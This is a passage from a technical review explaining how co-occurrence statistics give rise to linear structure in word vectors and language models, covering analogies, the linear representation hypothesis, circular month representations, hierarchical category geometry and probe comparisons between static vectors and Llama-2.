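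The fourth observation is the most informative, because it shows that the vectors can capture the link between *king* and *queen* without sentences that contain both, which seem like its natural source. In the model with eight attributes, the table has 65,536 entries, and deleting every pair of words that differ only in gender changes 256 of them. This disturbs the eigenvalues by an amount on the order of 16 (the square root of 256), while the eigenvalues that carry the attributes are on the order of 256. The gap widens with more attributes. *King* and *queen* differ in how they co-occur with thousands of other words, like *she*, *his* and *beard*, and the deletion leaves those entries in place. Korchinski and colleagues repeated the test on a Wikipedia table with 10,000 words and found only a minimal loss of accuracy.

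They also took a version with twelve attributes, randomly deleted all but 15 percent of the words, which left about 2 percent of the table, and added noise. Analogies still worked well. This matters because real vocabularies have no word for most combinations of attributes.

The independence of the attributes is an assumption, and the model's results depend mostly on it. The model cannot show that, in real text, gender affects which words appear near *king* just as it affects which words appear near *man*. The four observations and their counterparts in the Wikipedia data support the model. Korchinski and colleagues note that the model leaves out words with several senses, such as *bank*, and attributes that form hierarchies.

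### Two earlier proofs

The core of this argument is older. The creators of GloVe conjectured in 2014 that an analogy holds when, for every word w in the vocabulary,

P(w | king) / P(w | queen) ≈ P(w | man) / P(w | woman)

Taking logarithms of both sides gives PMI(w, king) − PMI(w, queen) ≈ PMI(w, man) − PMI(w, woman), which is the parallelogram relation in the column for each context word w. The later proofs derive this relation from different assumptions.

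Ethayarajh, Duvenaud and Hirst (2018), in *Towards Understanding Linear Word Analogies*, give a condition in terms of the four words alone. They define a shifted version of PMI:

csPMI(x, y) = PMI(x, y) + log P(x, y)

Under three strong assumptions, the squared distance between two word vectors falls linearly as csPMI rises. The assumptions are that the vectors reproduce the table without error, that every word is equally likely to appear near another copy of itself, and that each word's two vectors are the same up to a common scale. For *king*, *queen*, *man* and *woman* to form a parallelogram, opposite sides must have equal lengths, so *king* and *queen* must have the same csPMI as *man* and *woman*, and *king* and *man* the same as *queen* and *woman*. The four points must also lie in one plane. In real embeddings, the correlation between csPMI and squared distance was moderate, with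 a magnitude a little over 0.5.

In *Analogies Explained*, Allen and Hospedales (2019) say that *king* paraphrases the set {*man*, *royal*} if the words found around *king* are distributed like the words found where *man* and *royal* both occur. They prove that the PMI vector of *king* then equals the sum of the vectors for *man* and *royal*, plus explicit error terms. One error term measures how imperfect the paraphrase is, and the others measure how far *man* and *royal* depend on each other. The analogy "*man* is to *king* as *woman* is to *queen*" holds when *queen* also paraphrases {*woman*, *royal*} and the errors are small.

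The two groups criticised each other's work. Allen and Hospedales objected that equal opposite sides do not make a parallelogram in more than two dimensions. The requirement that the points lie in one plane resolves only part of this objection, because a flat bow-tie shape also has equal opposite sides. Ethayarajh and colleagues replied that the paraphrase account lacked systematic evidence that it holds in practice.

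The deletion result favours explanations based on the whole vocabulary. The csPMI condition depends on how often *king* and *queen* occur together. Deleting those co-occurrences makes the condition undefined, yet the analogy remains. The theorem may hold for vectors that reproduce every entry in the table, but real embeddings have too few dimensions to do that.

### What an analogy test measures

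Test scores may make the analogies look stronger than they are. Tal Linzen in 2016 and Anna Rogers and colleagues in 2017 pointed out that the standard test excludes the three input words as answers. Without this rule, the nearest word to *king* − *man* + *woman* is very often *king*.

With the made-up vectors above, the formula gives the point (3, 1). Suppose that *queen* is really at (1.5, 2.5), because its contexts differ from those of *king* in more than gender. It is then 2.12 from the formula's point, while *king* is exactly 2 away. *King* is the nearest word, but the test excludes it and marks *queen* as correct. This exclusion helps even more with plurals, since *rats* is probably the closest neighbour of *rat* before anything is added. A high score can therefore reflect how close the answer is to the third word rather than whether the two differences are parallel. Korchinski and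 colleagues define a stricter score that searches the whole vocabulary, including the input words.

Accuracy also depends on which relations are tested. GloVe got 75 percent on the original kind of test, but Lee and colleagues note that it fell below 30 percent on BATS, a larger benchmark that Gladkova and colleagues published in 2016. The attribute model may explain the drop. Making a noun plural changes the words that appear near it in much the same way for most nouns. Going from a whole to its part probably does not, because the context words that distinguish *car* from *wheel* have little to do with those that distinguish *tree* from *leaf*. If so, word statistics produce directions for only some relations.

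### From word pairs to next-word prediction

The last step of a language model has nearly the same form as word2vec. For a text x, the model multiplies its final activation f(x) with an output vector g(y) for each token y in its vocabulary:

P(y | x) = exp(f(x) · g(y)) / Σ exp(f(x) · g(y′))

The sum in the denominator is the same for every token, so it cancels when we compare two of them:

log [ P(queen | x) / P(king | x) ] = f(x) · [ g(queen) − g(king) ]

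In a language model, the dot product of an activation with the difference between two words' output vectors gives the log-odds between those words as the next word. The context is all the text before the next word, rather than one neighbouring word as in word2vec.

In *The Linear Representation Hypothesis and the Geometry of Large Language Models* (2024), Park, Choe and Veitch used this setting to separate three senses in which a concept such as gender can be linear. As Lee and colleagues summarise them, the first is that the differences between paired words (*king* and *queen*, *man* and *woman*) share a direction, the second is that a linear probe can measure the concept, and the third is that adding a vector to the activation changes the concept in the output. The added vector should leave unrelated concepts unchanged, so one that pushes the next word from *king* towards *queen* should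 not also push it towards French.

Connecting the three senses requires a way to measure angles, but training does not determine which one to use. *The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (2026) explains that stretching all the output vectors and adjusting the activations to compensate changes the angles between output vectors but leaves every prediction the same. Park and colleagues chose the causal inner product, under which the three senses are connected and concepts that can vary separately are at right angles.

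In Llama-2, Park and colleagues found shared directions for gender, for English to French and for country to capital, but not for part to whole. The right angles between concept directions are weaker evidence than they seem because, as Lee and colleagues point out, even random concepts are nearly at right angles in a space with thousands of dimensions. With 4,096 dimensions, the typical cosine between two random directions is about 0.016. Park and colleagues also built their 27 concepts largely from BATS, so part of the evidence for linear concepts in Llama-2 comes from a test designed for static word vectors.

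Jiang, Rajendran and colleagues (2024), in *On the Origins of Linear Representations in Large Language Models*, asked why training produces such directions. They also describe words by yes-or-no concepts, some of which a context settles and others it leaves open. For example, "The ruler of a kingdom is a" settles royalty but not gender. Their first theorem assumes that, in every context that leaves gender open, the odds of *queen* against *king* equal the odds of *woman* against *man*. The difference between the output vectors for *queen* and *king* then has the same dot product with the model's activation in each of these contexts as the difference between those for *woman* and *man*. The two differences must therefore be parallel, apart from any component orthogonal to all these activations. This is the GloVe conjecture with longer contexts, and Jiang and colleagues compare it to the earlier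 proofs for word vectors.

Their second argument does not require equal odds. In contexts that establish the gender as female, the correct probability of *king*, *man* or *actor* is zero. The formula above can approach zero but never reach it, so training keeps increasing f(x) · [g(queen) − g(king)], and likewise for the other pairs. The same few activations drive the changes in all these differences, and in the limit the differences point in the same direction. Jiang and colleagues proved this for a simplified problem with one concept, two contexts and a simpler loss function.

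They then trained small models on artificial data with three to seven concepts and random probabilities. The average cosine between differences for the same concept was at least 0.97. In Llama-2, they compared the change in activation between sentences and their translations with the matching differences between output vectors. Matching pairs aligned better than mismatched pairs, but much less closely than in the simulations.

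### Word statistics or training dynamics

The simulations suggest that gradient descent can produce concept directions from almost any statistics, which would weaken the case that word counts explain those directions. But the artificial vocabulary had a word for every combination of concepts, as in Korchinski and colleagues' model, so the data already had a regular structure before training. The zeros that the second argument relies on are also facts about the text, because they reflect that certain words do not follow certain contexts.

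Three other theoretical results suggest that linear structure comes from the data. Thrampoulidis's *Implicit Optimization Bias of Next-token Prediction in Linear Models* (2024) shows that when the context vectors are fixed, gradient descent picks a solution that reproduces the log-odds between the tokens that occur after a context. *Geometry of Semantics in Next-Token Prediction* (2025) extends the work that Levy and Goldberg began and derives concepts as principal components of the training statistics. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026), a survey, describes a 2024 theorem that, under certain conditions, models with identical output probabilities either all have a given linear property or all lack it. Under those conditions, the training process could affect whether a model has the property only by changing the model's predictions.

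Yang, Saxe and Latham (2026), in *How are linear representations learned?*, calculate both the route and the end point for a simple linear network with two concepts, such as shape and colour. They measure the alignment α as the cosine between the shape direction for red objects and the shape direction for blue ones. At the end of training,

α = (1 − √(ν₁ν₂)) / (1 + √(ν₁ν₂))

Here ν₁ is the strength of the interaction between shape and colour in the inputs, relative to the strength of shape alone, and ν₂ is the same ratio for the targets. α is 0.6 if both ratios are 0.25, and 1 if either is zero. In this two-layer network, the initial weights affect how high the alignment gets during training but not its final value. Unlike the limit theorem of Jiang and colleagues, the formula also gives a reason why real alignments are seldom perfect.

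Merullo, Smith and colleagues (2025) provide the most direct evidence from real language models in *On Linear Representations and Pretraining Data Frequency in Language Models*. They studied about two dozen factual relations, such as country to largest city and musician to instrument, in the open models OLMo-1B, OLMo-7B and GPT-J. For each relation, they fitted one linear map from the model's activation for the subject (*Miles Davis*) to its final activation just before it outputs the object (*trumpet*). They then used the map to edit the subject's activation so that the model would name another object from the same relation, such as *guitar*. They measured linearity mainly by how often these edits succeeded. They also counted how often each subject and object had appeared together in the training text.

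In the OLMo models, linearity correlated at 0.82 with these joint counts, compared with 0.66 for subject counts alone and 0.59 for object counts alone. Edits nearly always worked for relations whose subject-object pairs had co-occurred, on average, at least about 1,000 times for OLMo-7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo-1B. The point in training at which a relation passed the threshold made no difference. Relations with high counts were already linear after 41 billion tokens of a 2-trillion-token run.

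All the relations in a model go through the same training procedure, so something in the data must explain why only some become linear. On this evidence, word statistics explain more about which concepts get a direction, while training dynamics explain more about how well a concept's examples line up.

The joint count may still not be the cause, because models also recall frequent facts best, and Merullo and colleagues found it hard to separate frequency from recall. One exception partly separates them. OLMo-7B named the right constellation for 84 percent of stars, but the edits worked only 44 percent of the time, and a star and its constellation had co-occurred only about 21 times on average. So the model can recall facts without a single linear map.

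If analogies in word vectors survive the removal of every joint occurrence of the paired words, as the deletion experiments suggest, then the count for *France* and *Paris* may matter mainly because it indicates how much text there is about both. Testing this would require training models on corpora that differ only in those joint occurrences. Merullo and colleagues did not do this, and Lee and colleagues list causation as an open question.

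### The last layer and the layers before it

The proofs by Park and colleagues and by Jiang and colleagues both start from the formula for P(y | x), so they apply only to the activation just before the output. Experiments usually find the clearest directions in earlier layers. Lee and colleagues cite a study of a 28-layer model in which probes and steering for properties such as truthfulness, sycophancy and refusal both worked best at layer 15. Merullo and colleagues also took their subject activations from a middle layer, but they report a correlation rather than a proof.

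Two findings provide partial explanations. Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues point to several studies in which language models learned pairwise word statistics before more complex ones, so later computation may build on a layout that resembles a word embedding. Yang and colleagues prove that two common nonlinear functions in neural networks weaken the alignment of concept directions, and they report the same effect in Google's Gemma 4. Neither result predicts the layer at which a direction should be strongest. The existing proofs cover only layer 28, so they don't justify a probe at layer 15.

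## Mathematical evidence: why months form circles and categories form trees

Korchinski and colleagues' model explains parallelograms by giving each word a list of yes-or-no attributes. Such attributes suit *king* and *queen*, but a month's place in the year, the date of a battle and the location of a city are matters of degree. Categories are nested, with *bird* under *animal* and *animal* under *organism*. Language models represent months as a circle and categories as a tree, and in 2026 two overlapping groups of researchers derived both shapes from co-occurrence counts.

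### Circles in language models

*Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear* (Engels, Michaud and colleagues, 2024) reports that the days of the week, the months and the years of the twentieth century each lie in order around a circle in layer 7 of GPT-2 small. It reports the same for the days and months in Mistral 7B, a larger model.

Engels and colleagues found these circles through a general search based on SAEs. Two directions are enough to span a circle, but nearly every point on it would then need both. An SAE is trained to use few directions for each activation, so it does better with many directions that each point at a different part of the circle. Neighbouring directions have high cosines, so the search linked all dictionary directions whose cosine exceeded a threshold. Engels and colleagues then rebuilt the activations from one linked group at a time and looked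 at the resulting shapes.

They also defined when a two-dimensional feature is more than a pair of ordinary features. It is *irreducible* if no rotation splits it into two statistically independent numbers or into parts that are never active together. Latitude and longitude are their example of the first kind of split, and dog breeds are their example of the second. A circle cannot be split in either way. A point at its far right must be at middle height, so one coordinate constrains the other however the axes are rotated.

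### From intervals to a circle

Karkada, Korchinski and colleagues start from one assumption about text, which they call translation symmetry: how strongly two months are associated depends only on the interval between them. January and March are then as strongly associated as June and August. With four seasons in place of twelve months, a made-up table of associations might look like this:

| | *winter* | *spring* | *summer* | *autumn* |
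|---|---|---|---|---|
| *winter* | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| *spring* | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.1 |
| *summer* | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 | 0.4 |
| *autumn* | 0.4 | 0.1 | 0.4 | 1 |

Each row of the matrix is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last entry moved to the front. Such a matrix is called circulant, and its eigenvectors are sines and cosines.

For example, the list (1, 0, −1, 0) is a cosine wave read off at four points of the year. Multiplying the table by it gives 1 − 0.1 = 0.9 for *winter*, 0.4 − 0.4 = 0 for *spring*, −0.9 for *summer* and 0 for *autumn*. The result is the original list times 0.9, so the list is an eigenvector with eigenvalue 0.9. The matching sine wave, (0, 1, 0, −1), has the same eigenvalue. The list (1, 1, 1, 1) has the largest eigenvalue, 1.9, but its entries are the same for every season, so it disappears when we subtract the average.

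As in the previous section, a word's coordinate is its entry in an eigenvector (scaled to length 1) times the square root of the eigenvalue. The cosine and sine waves put *winter* at (0.67, 0), *spring* at (0, 0.67), *summer* at (−0.67, 0) and *autumn* at (0, −0.67). These points lie on a circle in calendar order. The last eigenvector, (1, −1, 1, −1), has an eigenvalue of 0.3. It places *winter* and *summer* 0.27 above the plane and the other two 0.27 below it, which bends the circle into a saddle. Karkada and colleagues plot the same shape for the real months under the heading "Calendar Pringles".

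For longer lists of words they assume that the association decays exponentially with the interval. If the whole year has length 2 and s is the distance over which the association falls by a factor of e, the squared amplitude of the nth wave is

aₙ² = 2s / (1 + s²k²), with k = πn

where n is the number of times the wave repeats in a year. With s = 0.5, or three months, the first three values are about 0.29, 0.09 and 0.04. The once-a-year wave, which draws the circle, is about three times as strong as the next. This formula holds in the limit of very many evenly spaced words. The exact version for twelve months gives 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05, and the circle then accounts for about 56 percent of the months' total variance. A plot of the top two components shows a clean circle partly because it leaves out the rest.

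The assumption fits real text well. In 2.7 billion words of Wikipedia, the association between two months falls roughly along the predicted curve as the interval between them grows, whichever months they are. Only a month's association with itself clearly departs from the curve, and this departure adds about the same amount to every eigenvalue, so it doesn't change their order. *May* is out of place because it is also a verb, and Karkada and colleagues left it out when they computed the components. They also treated each date, such as *January 1*, as a single word, and the 365 dates formed a loop with the predicted overtones.

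They got the relative sizes of the waves right but usually not the absolute sizes. The simple version of the theory assumes that the table has no negative eigenvalues, but about half of the real table's eigenvalues are negative.

The circle of months was therefore already in word statistics, but interpretability researchers saw it first. Engels and colleagues found the loops in language models. Only later did Karkada and colleagues present the loops in static word vectors as their own observation, and the explanation from word counts also followed the language-model finding.

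### Years and places

Unlike months, years do not wrap around, so 1700 has no special association with 2020. The corners of the matrix are therefore empty, and it is no longer circulant. Karkada and colleagues still solved the problem exactly for associations that decay exponentially with the time between years. The components are again waves, but their frequencies are not whole numbers, and the years lie along an open curve that bends more in each additional dimension. Wikipedia vectors for 1700 to 2020 follow the predicted curves except for kinks at the two world wars, where the large number of articles about those years breaks the symmetry.

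A linear probe can recover a date because its weighted sum is here a sum of waves, which can approximate a straight line. In the periodic case that the theorem covers, the slowest wave accounts for 61 percent of the variance of the coordinate, the first five waves for 89 percent and the first ten for 94 percent. The slow waves have the largest amplitudes, so they are the ones that compression keeps. A probe on the top few components therefore gets the date roughly right, and each further component makes the estimate more accurate.

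Karkada and colleagues tested this on static vectors for the years 1900 to 2020, fitting probes to 60 years and testing them on the rest. The error on the training years fell at about the predicted rate. With 60 components and no penalty on large weights, the probe could fit its 60 training years perfectly, but its error on the other years rose sharply.

The same reasoning applies to a map, with waves that run across it in two directions. Halving the squared error takes about twice as many components for a timeline and four times as many for a map. For the 48 contiguous US states, Karkada and colleagues built a theoretical table in which association depends only on the distance between two states' centres. They compared its top components with those of word vectors, a text-embedding model and Gemma 2 2B, a small language model from Google. In each case the top components vary slowly across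 the country. This evidence is weaker than the evidence from the months, because they compared pictures and chose the decay settings by eye. For Gemma, they also dropped the first component because it mainly separated states with two-word names, such as New York, from the others.

Louwerse and Zwaan used the same idea in their 2009 study of cities, but they could test it only by checking whether a map emerged. The new theory predicts which components encode the map, in what order, and how accurate a probe on them will be.

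### Removing the months from each other's company

If the circle comes from how often months appear together, removing that information should destroy it. Karkada and colleagues tested this by editing the table of co-occurrence counts so that every pair of months appeared together exactly as often as chance predicts. Their abstract instead describes removing all sentences in which two months co-occur. Editing the counts is the cleaner test, since deleting whole sentences would also have removed the other words in them.

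The months still formed a circle in the right order. The dot products between the new month vectors were even close to the original month–month associations that the edit had erased.

As with analogies that survive the deletion of their word pairs, the explanation is that many other words carry the information. *Ski* appears more often with *December* than with *August*, while *beach* and *hurricane* appear more often with *August*. The edit changed only 144 of the table's 625 million entries and left the seasonal words' associations with the months in place. Vectors with 25,000 dimensions, one for each word, could still have reproduced the blank entries for pairs of months, but Karkada and colleagues used 1,000 dimensions.

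To check this explanation, they built a small table from the twelve months and ten strongly seasonal words, again erasing the months' associations with each other. The circle reappeared, but not when they replaced the seasonal words with the number words from *one* to *seventeen*. The reconstruction improved as they added more helper words, and seasonal words worked better than random ones. They had picked the seasonal words for their strong ties to the months' vectors, so these words were expected to carry information about the season, but the test also shows that ten of them are enough to recover the circle.

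A model can learn to place the months in a circle from text about snow, harvests and holidays, because such text also contains the order of the months. A probe that finds the circle therefore does not show that the model read lists of months or worked out the calendar.

### Categories and right angles

Park, Choe and colleagues (2024), in *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, extended the linear representation hypothesis to categories, which have no natural opposite. They give a category such as *animal* a vector of its own. Their main claim about hierarchies is that whatever distinguishes a bird from other animals lies at right angles to what makes it an animal:

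(v(bird) − v(animal)) · v(animal) = 0

Park and colleagues derive this from what a concept vector should do. Steering a model from *bird* to *fish* should change which animal the text is about, but not the probability that it is about an animal. They tested the claim in Gemma 2B across the hierarchy in WordNet, the hand-built dictionary of word relations, and found cosines near zero. They also claim that a set of sibling categories forms a simplex, which is a triangle for three categories and a tetrahedron for four.

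*Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* (2025) argues that both results are trivially true in high-dimensional spaces. Sets of random words form simplices just as animal categories do. Random output vectors from an untrained model also show the same right angles after whitening, which rescales the space so that the vectors vary equally in every direction.

Near-orthogonality is easy to obtain. In simulations by Jiang and colleagues, concepts ended up nearly at right angles when there were enough dimensions, even if they depended on each other in the data. But the test for hierarchies looks harder to pass. If v(bird) and v(animal) were unrelated vectors of equal length at right angles to each other, the cosine between v(bird) − v(animal) and v(animal) would be −0.71. The cosine is zero only if the vector for *bird* contains the vector for *animal* as a part. Park and colleagues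 used random parents as a control and got cosines far from zero. Lee and colleagues reply that the control was bound to fail, because subtracting any unrelated vector leaves a large negative overlap with it.

That leaves the true parents, and here a simplified calculation helps. Suppose *animal* covers 100 words, 10 of which are birds, and every word has a random vector of length 1 at right angles to all the others. Let each category's vector be the average of its words' vectors. Then

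v(animal) · v(animal) = 100 × (1/100)² = 1/100

v(bird) · v(animal) = 10 × (1/10) × (1/100) = 1/100

The dot products v(bird) · v(animal) and v(animal) · v(animal) are equal, so v(bird) − v(animal) is exactly orthogonal to v(animal), although the word vectors contain no information about birds or animals. The two averages overlap because they include the same ten words. Park and colleagues use a more elaborate estimator than a plain average, but it also builds the parent's vector from its descendants' words. I expect most of the effect to carry over, which would make the right angles poor evidence of anything the model has learned.

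In a later test with a similar result, *Concept vectors reflect only the symmetric part of the conceptual structure* (2026) applied the estimator to 32 mathematical structures in two language models, using activations for texts about each one. The cosine was about −0.67 for true parents and −0.70 for random ones, so concept vectors were almost as unrelated to their true parents as to random ones. This may be because each concept had its own texts.

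### From co-occurrence to trees

None of this means that language models lack a hierarchy, only that the right angles do not establish one. Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, derive a different and more specific pattern. They begin with a measurement. In Wikipedia, the average association between two nouns falls with the number of "is a" links between them in WordNet, and an exponential curve fits the decline:

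f(d) = 1.967 × e^(−1.235d)

Every further link cuts the association by about 70 percent, from 0.57 at one link to 0.17 at two and 0.05 at three.

They then ask what eigenvectors such a table must have when the hierarchy is a symmetric tree. Their example has *organism* at the top, *plant* and *animal* below it, and *flower*, *tree*, *bird* and *fish* at the bottom. Swapping the plant branch for the animal branch leaves all the distances unchanged. Because of this symmetry, each eigenvector either treats all words at one level alike or contrasts the two branches below a single word. With their fitted curve, the seven-word table has these largest eigenvalues:

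| Component | Eigenvalue | What it separates |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.47 | Nothing between branches; all words have the same sign |
| 2 | 2.71 | *Plant*, *flower*, *tree* from *animal*, *bird*, *fish* |
| 3 and 4 | 1.80 each | *Flower* from *tree*; *bird* from *fish* |

The broad split comes first because more words contribute to it. Each of the six words below *organism* is closer to the words on its own side of the tree than to any on the other side. *Flower*, for example, is closer to *plant* and *tree* than to any of the animal words. All six words therefore reinforce the contrast between plants and animals, while only two reinforce the contrast between *bird* and *fish*. Nava and Wyart prove that, among the leading contrasts, a split higher in the tree never has a smaller eigenvalue than one lower down, as long as the association stays positive and falls with distance. A compressed embedding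 therefore keeps the difference between plants and animals before the difference between a daisy and a poppy.

To test the theory, they sampled trees of 15 words from WordNet, up to 5,000 for each top word, and computed word2vec-style vectors from Wikipedia counts. For each tree, they measured how much the space spanned by the top k components of the real vectors overlaps with the space spanned by the top k predicted components. Perfect agreement scores 1, and a random set of k components would score k/15 on average. As a control, they shuffled the vectors among the words.

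The real vectors scored well above the shuffled ones for trees under *organism* and *cognition*, and the advantage held across the other testable top words. When the test was repeated on Gemma 2B, its output vectors also aligned with the predicted components far better than shuffled vectors did. The conclusion was similar with and without whitening.

Shuffling the labels answers the objection about random vectors. It keeps the vectors and their near-right angles and destroys only the link between words and positions in the tree, so random vectors would do no better than vectors with shuffled labels. I find this control much stronger evidence than Nava and Wyart's other comparison, in which vectors built from co-occurrence alone reproduced the right angles that Park and colleagues found. By the calculation above, random vectors might reproduce them too.

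The trees in these tests are more orderly than most of the vocabulary. Every word above the bottom level has exactly two words directly below it, and every word is a single token in Gemma with only one sense within the set. The theorems extend to other regular trees but hold only approximately for lopsided ones.

Hierarchy in word vectors is an older finding. Nava and Wyart cite a 2014 study by Fu and colleagues, in which a linear map predicted the word2vec vector of a general term from that of a more specific one. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) fits similar linear maps to language models, from a specific term's activation at an earlier layer to the general term's activation at a later one. It also covers multi-token names, such as *Babe Ruth*, who falls under *baseball player*. Contextual activations make this easier because one vector can represent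 the whole name.

### How far the proofs reach

All of these theorems concern word embeddings, whose vectors follow from the matrix M\*. No one has derived the circle or the tree for a transformer, where the evidence is only a detailed resemblance. In Gemma 2 2B, Karkada and colleagues took activations for prompts such as "The month of the year is January" and found the predicted circle for months and open curve for years. The exceptions had causes outside the theory. For instance, Gemma splits years into digits, so 1735, 1835 and 1935 get similar activations. *May* was displaced from the circle, but when the prompt made clear that it was a month, the displacement faded over the layers, which cannot happen in a model with one fixed vector per word.

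The word2vec explanation applies more directly to the tree result in Gemma 2B, because output vectors serve nearly the same function in a language model as context vectors do in word2vec. For the months, the most convincing experiment would be to train a language model on text without the months' co-occurrences. Karkada and colleagues ran their perturbation only on word vectors.

Nava and Wyart go further than their evidence when they conclude that the organisation of word embeddings "may be useful for function, but is not driven by it". The conclusion is fair for word2vec, which uses its vectors only to predict neighbouring words. In a language model, however, training could strengthen or distort a shape that originally came from word statistics. Their results show that hierarchy can be explained without a special mechanism, but they don't rule one out.

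A model may or may not use a shape that has a statistical origin. Engels and colleagues intervened on Mistral 7B and Llama 3 8B and report that both models used their circles for sums such as adding days to a weekday. However, *Spokes, not a Ring* (Gupta, Fruengel and Heimersheim, 2026) cites work in which a model represents a cyclic concept as a circle without computing with it.

Gupta and colleagues also ask whether the weekdays form a continuous circle or just seven separate points. Engels and colleagues had found that words for early or late times shift a day's activation towards the day before or after, as if the circle represented continuous time. Gupta and colleagues found the same shifts in Llama-3.1-8B, but of at most 6.3 degrees, while neighbouring days were 44 to 60 degrees apart. Phrases unrelated to time, such as "very rainy", moved the activations about as much. Nearly all the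 information about the hour lay outside the plane of the circle. In ordinary web text, the activations clustered at the seven days and left the arcs between them empty.

This is expected if the circle comes from word counts. The theory uses the associations among seven words to derive seven points in calendar order. There is no word for the time halfway between Monday and Tuesday, so the counts contain no information about what should lie between those two points.

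## Controlled comparisons: static word vectors on tests designed for language models

If maps, circles and trees follow from co-occurrence counts, static word vectors should do well on the tests that interpretability researchers run on language models. The derivations don't establish how well, but researchers can measure this with a static baseline, by running the same probe on static word vectors and on the language model's vectors.

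### The map in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark collected six datasets of names with known positions in space or time. One has 39,585 places around the world, including cities, lakes and churches. Another has 37,539 historical figures with their years of death. They scored their linear probes by R², the share of the variation in the true values that the predictions account for:

R² = 1 − (sum of squared errors) / (sum of squared distances from the average)

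R² is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for always guessing the average, and negative for predictions worse than that. Errors can be large even when R² is decent. The typical error is √(1 − R²) times what guessing the average would give, which is 71 percent at an R² of 0.5 and 35 percent at 0.88.

| Dataset | Llama-2-7B | Llama-2-70B |
|---|---|---|
| World places | 0.88 | 0.91 |
| US places | 0.80 | 0.86 |
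| New York City places | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (date) | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The scores rose through the first half of each model's layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better. Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models had learned more than superficial statistics and had "basic ingredients of a world model".

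They also raised a serious objection to their own result. Suppose the model has one direction for each country and no map. A latitude probe could add up those directions, weighting each by its country's latitude. Every place would then land at the centre of its country, and the map would come from the probe's training labels. To check, they held out one country at a time when training the probe. For each place, they measured the share of other places that the probe put closer to that place's true location than it put the place itself, so chance is 0.5. In the 70B model, holding out a place's country raised this error from 0.07 to 0.16. The probe put held-out countries in roughly the right position relative to the others, but in the wrong absolute position. Gurnee and Tegmark called this weak evidence for learned coordinates, since features for regions larger than a country could also produce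 it.

In *muddles about models*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus replied that the finding was "not even remotely new". He pointed to the LSA city maps of 2009 and a 2017 study of several older techniques, and he doubted that language models did any better. That doubt is easy to test, unlike the argument over what counts as a world model.

### An earlier comparison with word2vec

A partial test already existed. Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard (2021), in *Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?*, trained probes to predict the coordinates of 3,527 cities, using word2vec vectors and the activations of several early transformers. These are the average errors in kilometres:

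| Vectors | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| word2vec | 3,447 | 2,612 |
| BERT-large | 3,077 | 3,315 |
| RoBERTa-large | 3,686 | 3,876 |
| GPT-2 | 4,498 | 4,613 |

Probes trained on shuffled coordinates missed by about 7,000 to 8,000 km, so all four sets of vectors contained geographic information, enough to get the continent roughly right. BERT-large was slightly ahead with the linear probe, and word2vec was clearly ahead with the nonlinear one. Liétard and colleagues concluded that the transformers were not significantly better than word2vec and that all of the models had learned only limited geography.

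Gurnee and Tegmark blamed the size of the models, the largest of which had 345 million parameters. They describe this as 500 times fewer than Llama-2-70B, but the ratio is closer to 200. Later results partly support their explanation. *Are Large Language Models Geospatially Knowledgeable?* (2023) compares word2vec's error of 2,612 km with the errors of newer models asked directly for a city's coordinates. LLaMA-7B, the predecessor of Llama-2-7B, missed by 1,082 km on average and gave a usable answer for 84 percent of the cities. But OPT-6.7B, which is nearly the same size, missed by 3,085 km with the same prompt and answered for only 21 percent, so size is clearly not the whole explanation.

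The amount of training text probably matters as much. Gurnee and Tegmark suspect that Llama-2 beat Pythia, a family of open research models, because it was trained on 2 trillion tokens and Pythia on 300 billion. In the 2021 study, word2vec had the larger corpus, with 150 billion words of news by Liétard and colleagues' count, compared with about 3.3 billion words for BERT. The near-tie is therefore a poor guide to how static vectors compare with a well-trained transformer. It did show that word2vec was a serious baseline, but Gurnee and Tegmark reported no score for static vectors on their own set of places.

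### The same places and dates, with static vectors

Barenholtz (2026), in *World Properties without World Models*, supplied the missing scores for static word vectors, using the world places and historical figures that Gurnee and Tegmark had released. He kept their training and test split and used the same kind of ridge regression, but replaced the activations with the average of the static vectors for the words in each name. He also scored activations from Llama-2-7B and Pythia-2.8B on the same items, choosing each model's layer without using the test data.

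| Vectors | Latitude R² | Longitude R² | Year of death R² |
|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.50 |
| word2vec | 0.54 | 0.57 | 0.42 |
| fastText | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.57 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 | 0.79 | 0.70 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 | 0.88 | 0.78 |

(The fastText row covers a slightly different set of names, because fastText has vectors for more words.)

Using the same items made a large difference. In an earlier version of the paper, Barenholtz tested GloVe and word2vec on 100 cities he chose himself, and they scored between 0.66 and 0.87 on coordinates, close to the language models' published scores. On the released places, many of which are obscure, the same vectors score about 0.5.

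Language models do this much better than the older techniques, so Marcus's doubt was misplaced. GloVe leaves 53 percent of the variance in latitude unexplained, while Llama-2 leaves 12 percent. Most of the gain comes from the transformer's layers. When Barenholtz averaged the vectors that the two transformers look up for a name's tokens, before any layer has processed them, R² was only 0.52 to 0.60, so a better way of combining the parts of a name doesn't explain the gain. Llama-2's longer activations don't explain it either, since compressing them to 300 dimensions, the length of a GloVe vector, lowers the scores by only one or two hundredths.

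Half the variance is still a lot for vectors built only from which words occur together. To find the words that carry the information, Barenholtz tested whether a place's similarity to each of 15,923 common words correlates with its longitude or latitude. Eastern places are closer to British spellings such as *organising* and *centred*, western places to *UCLA* and *Purdue*, and southern places to *Mozambican* and *dengue*. No single word's similarity has a correlation above 0.45 with either coordinate, but a probe can combine hundreds of words. Country names carry more of the information than most words. Removing the 20 dimensions they span lowered GloVe's R² by about 0.09, compared with 0.03 to 0.06 for matched random words, but most of the geographic information remained.

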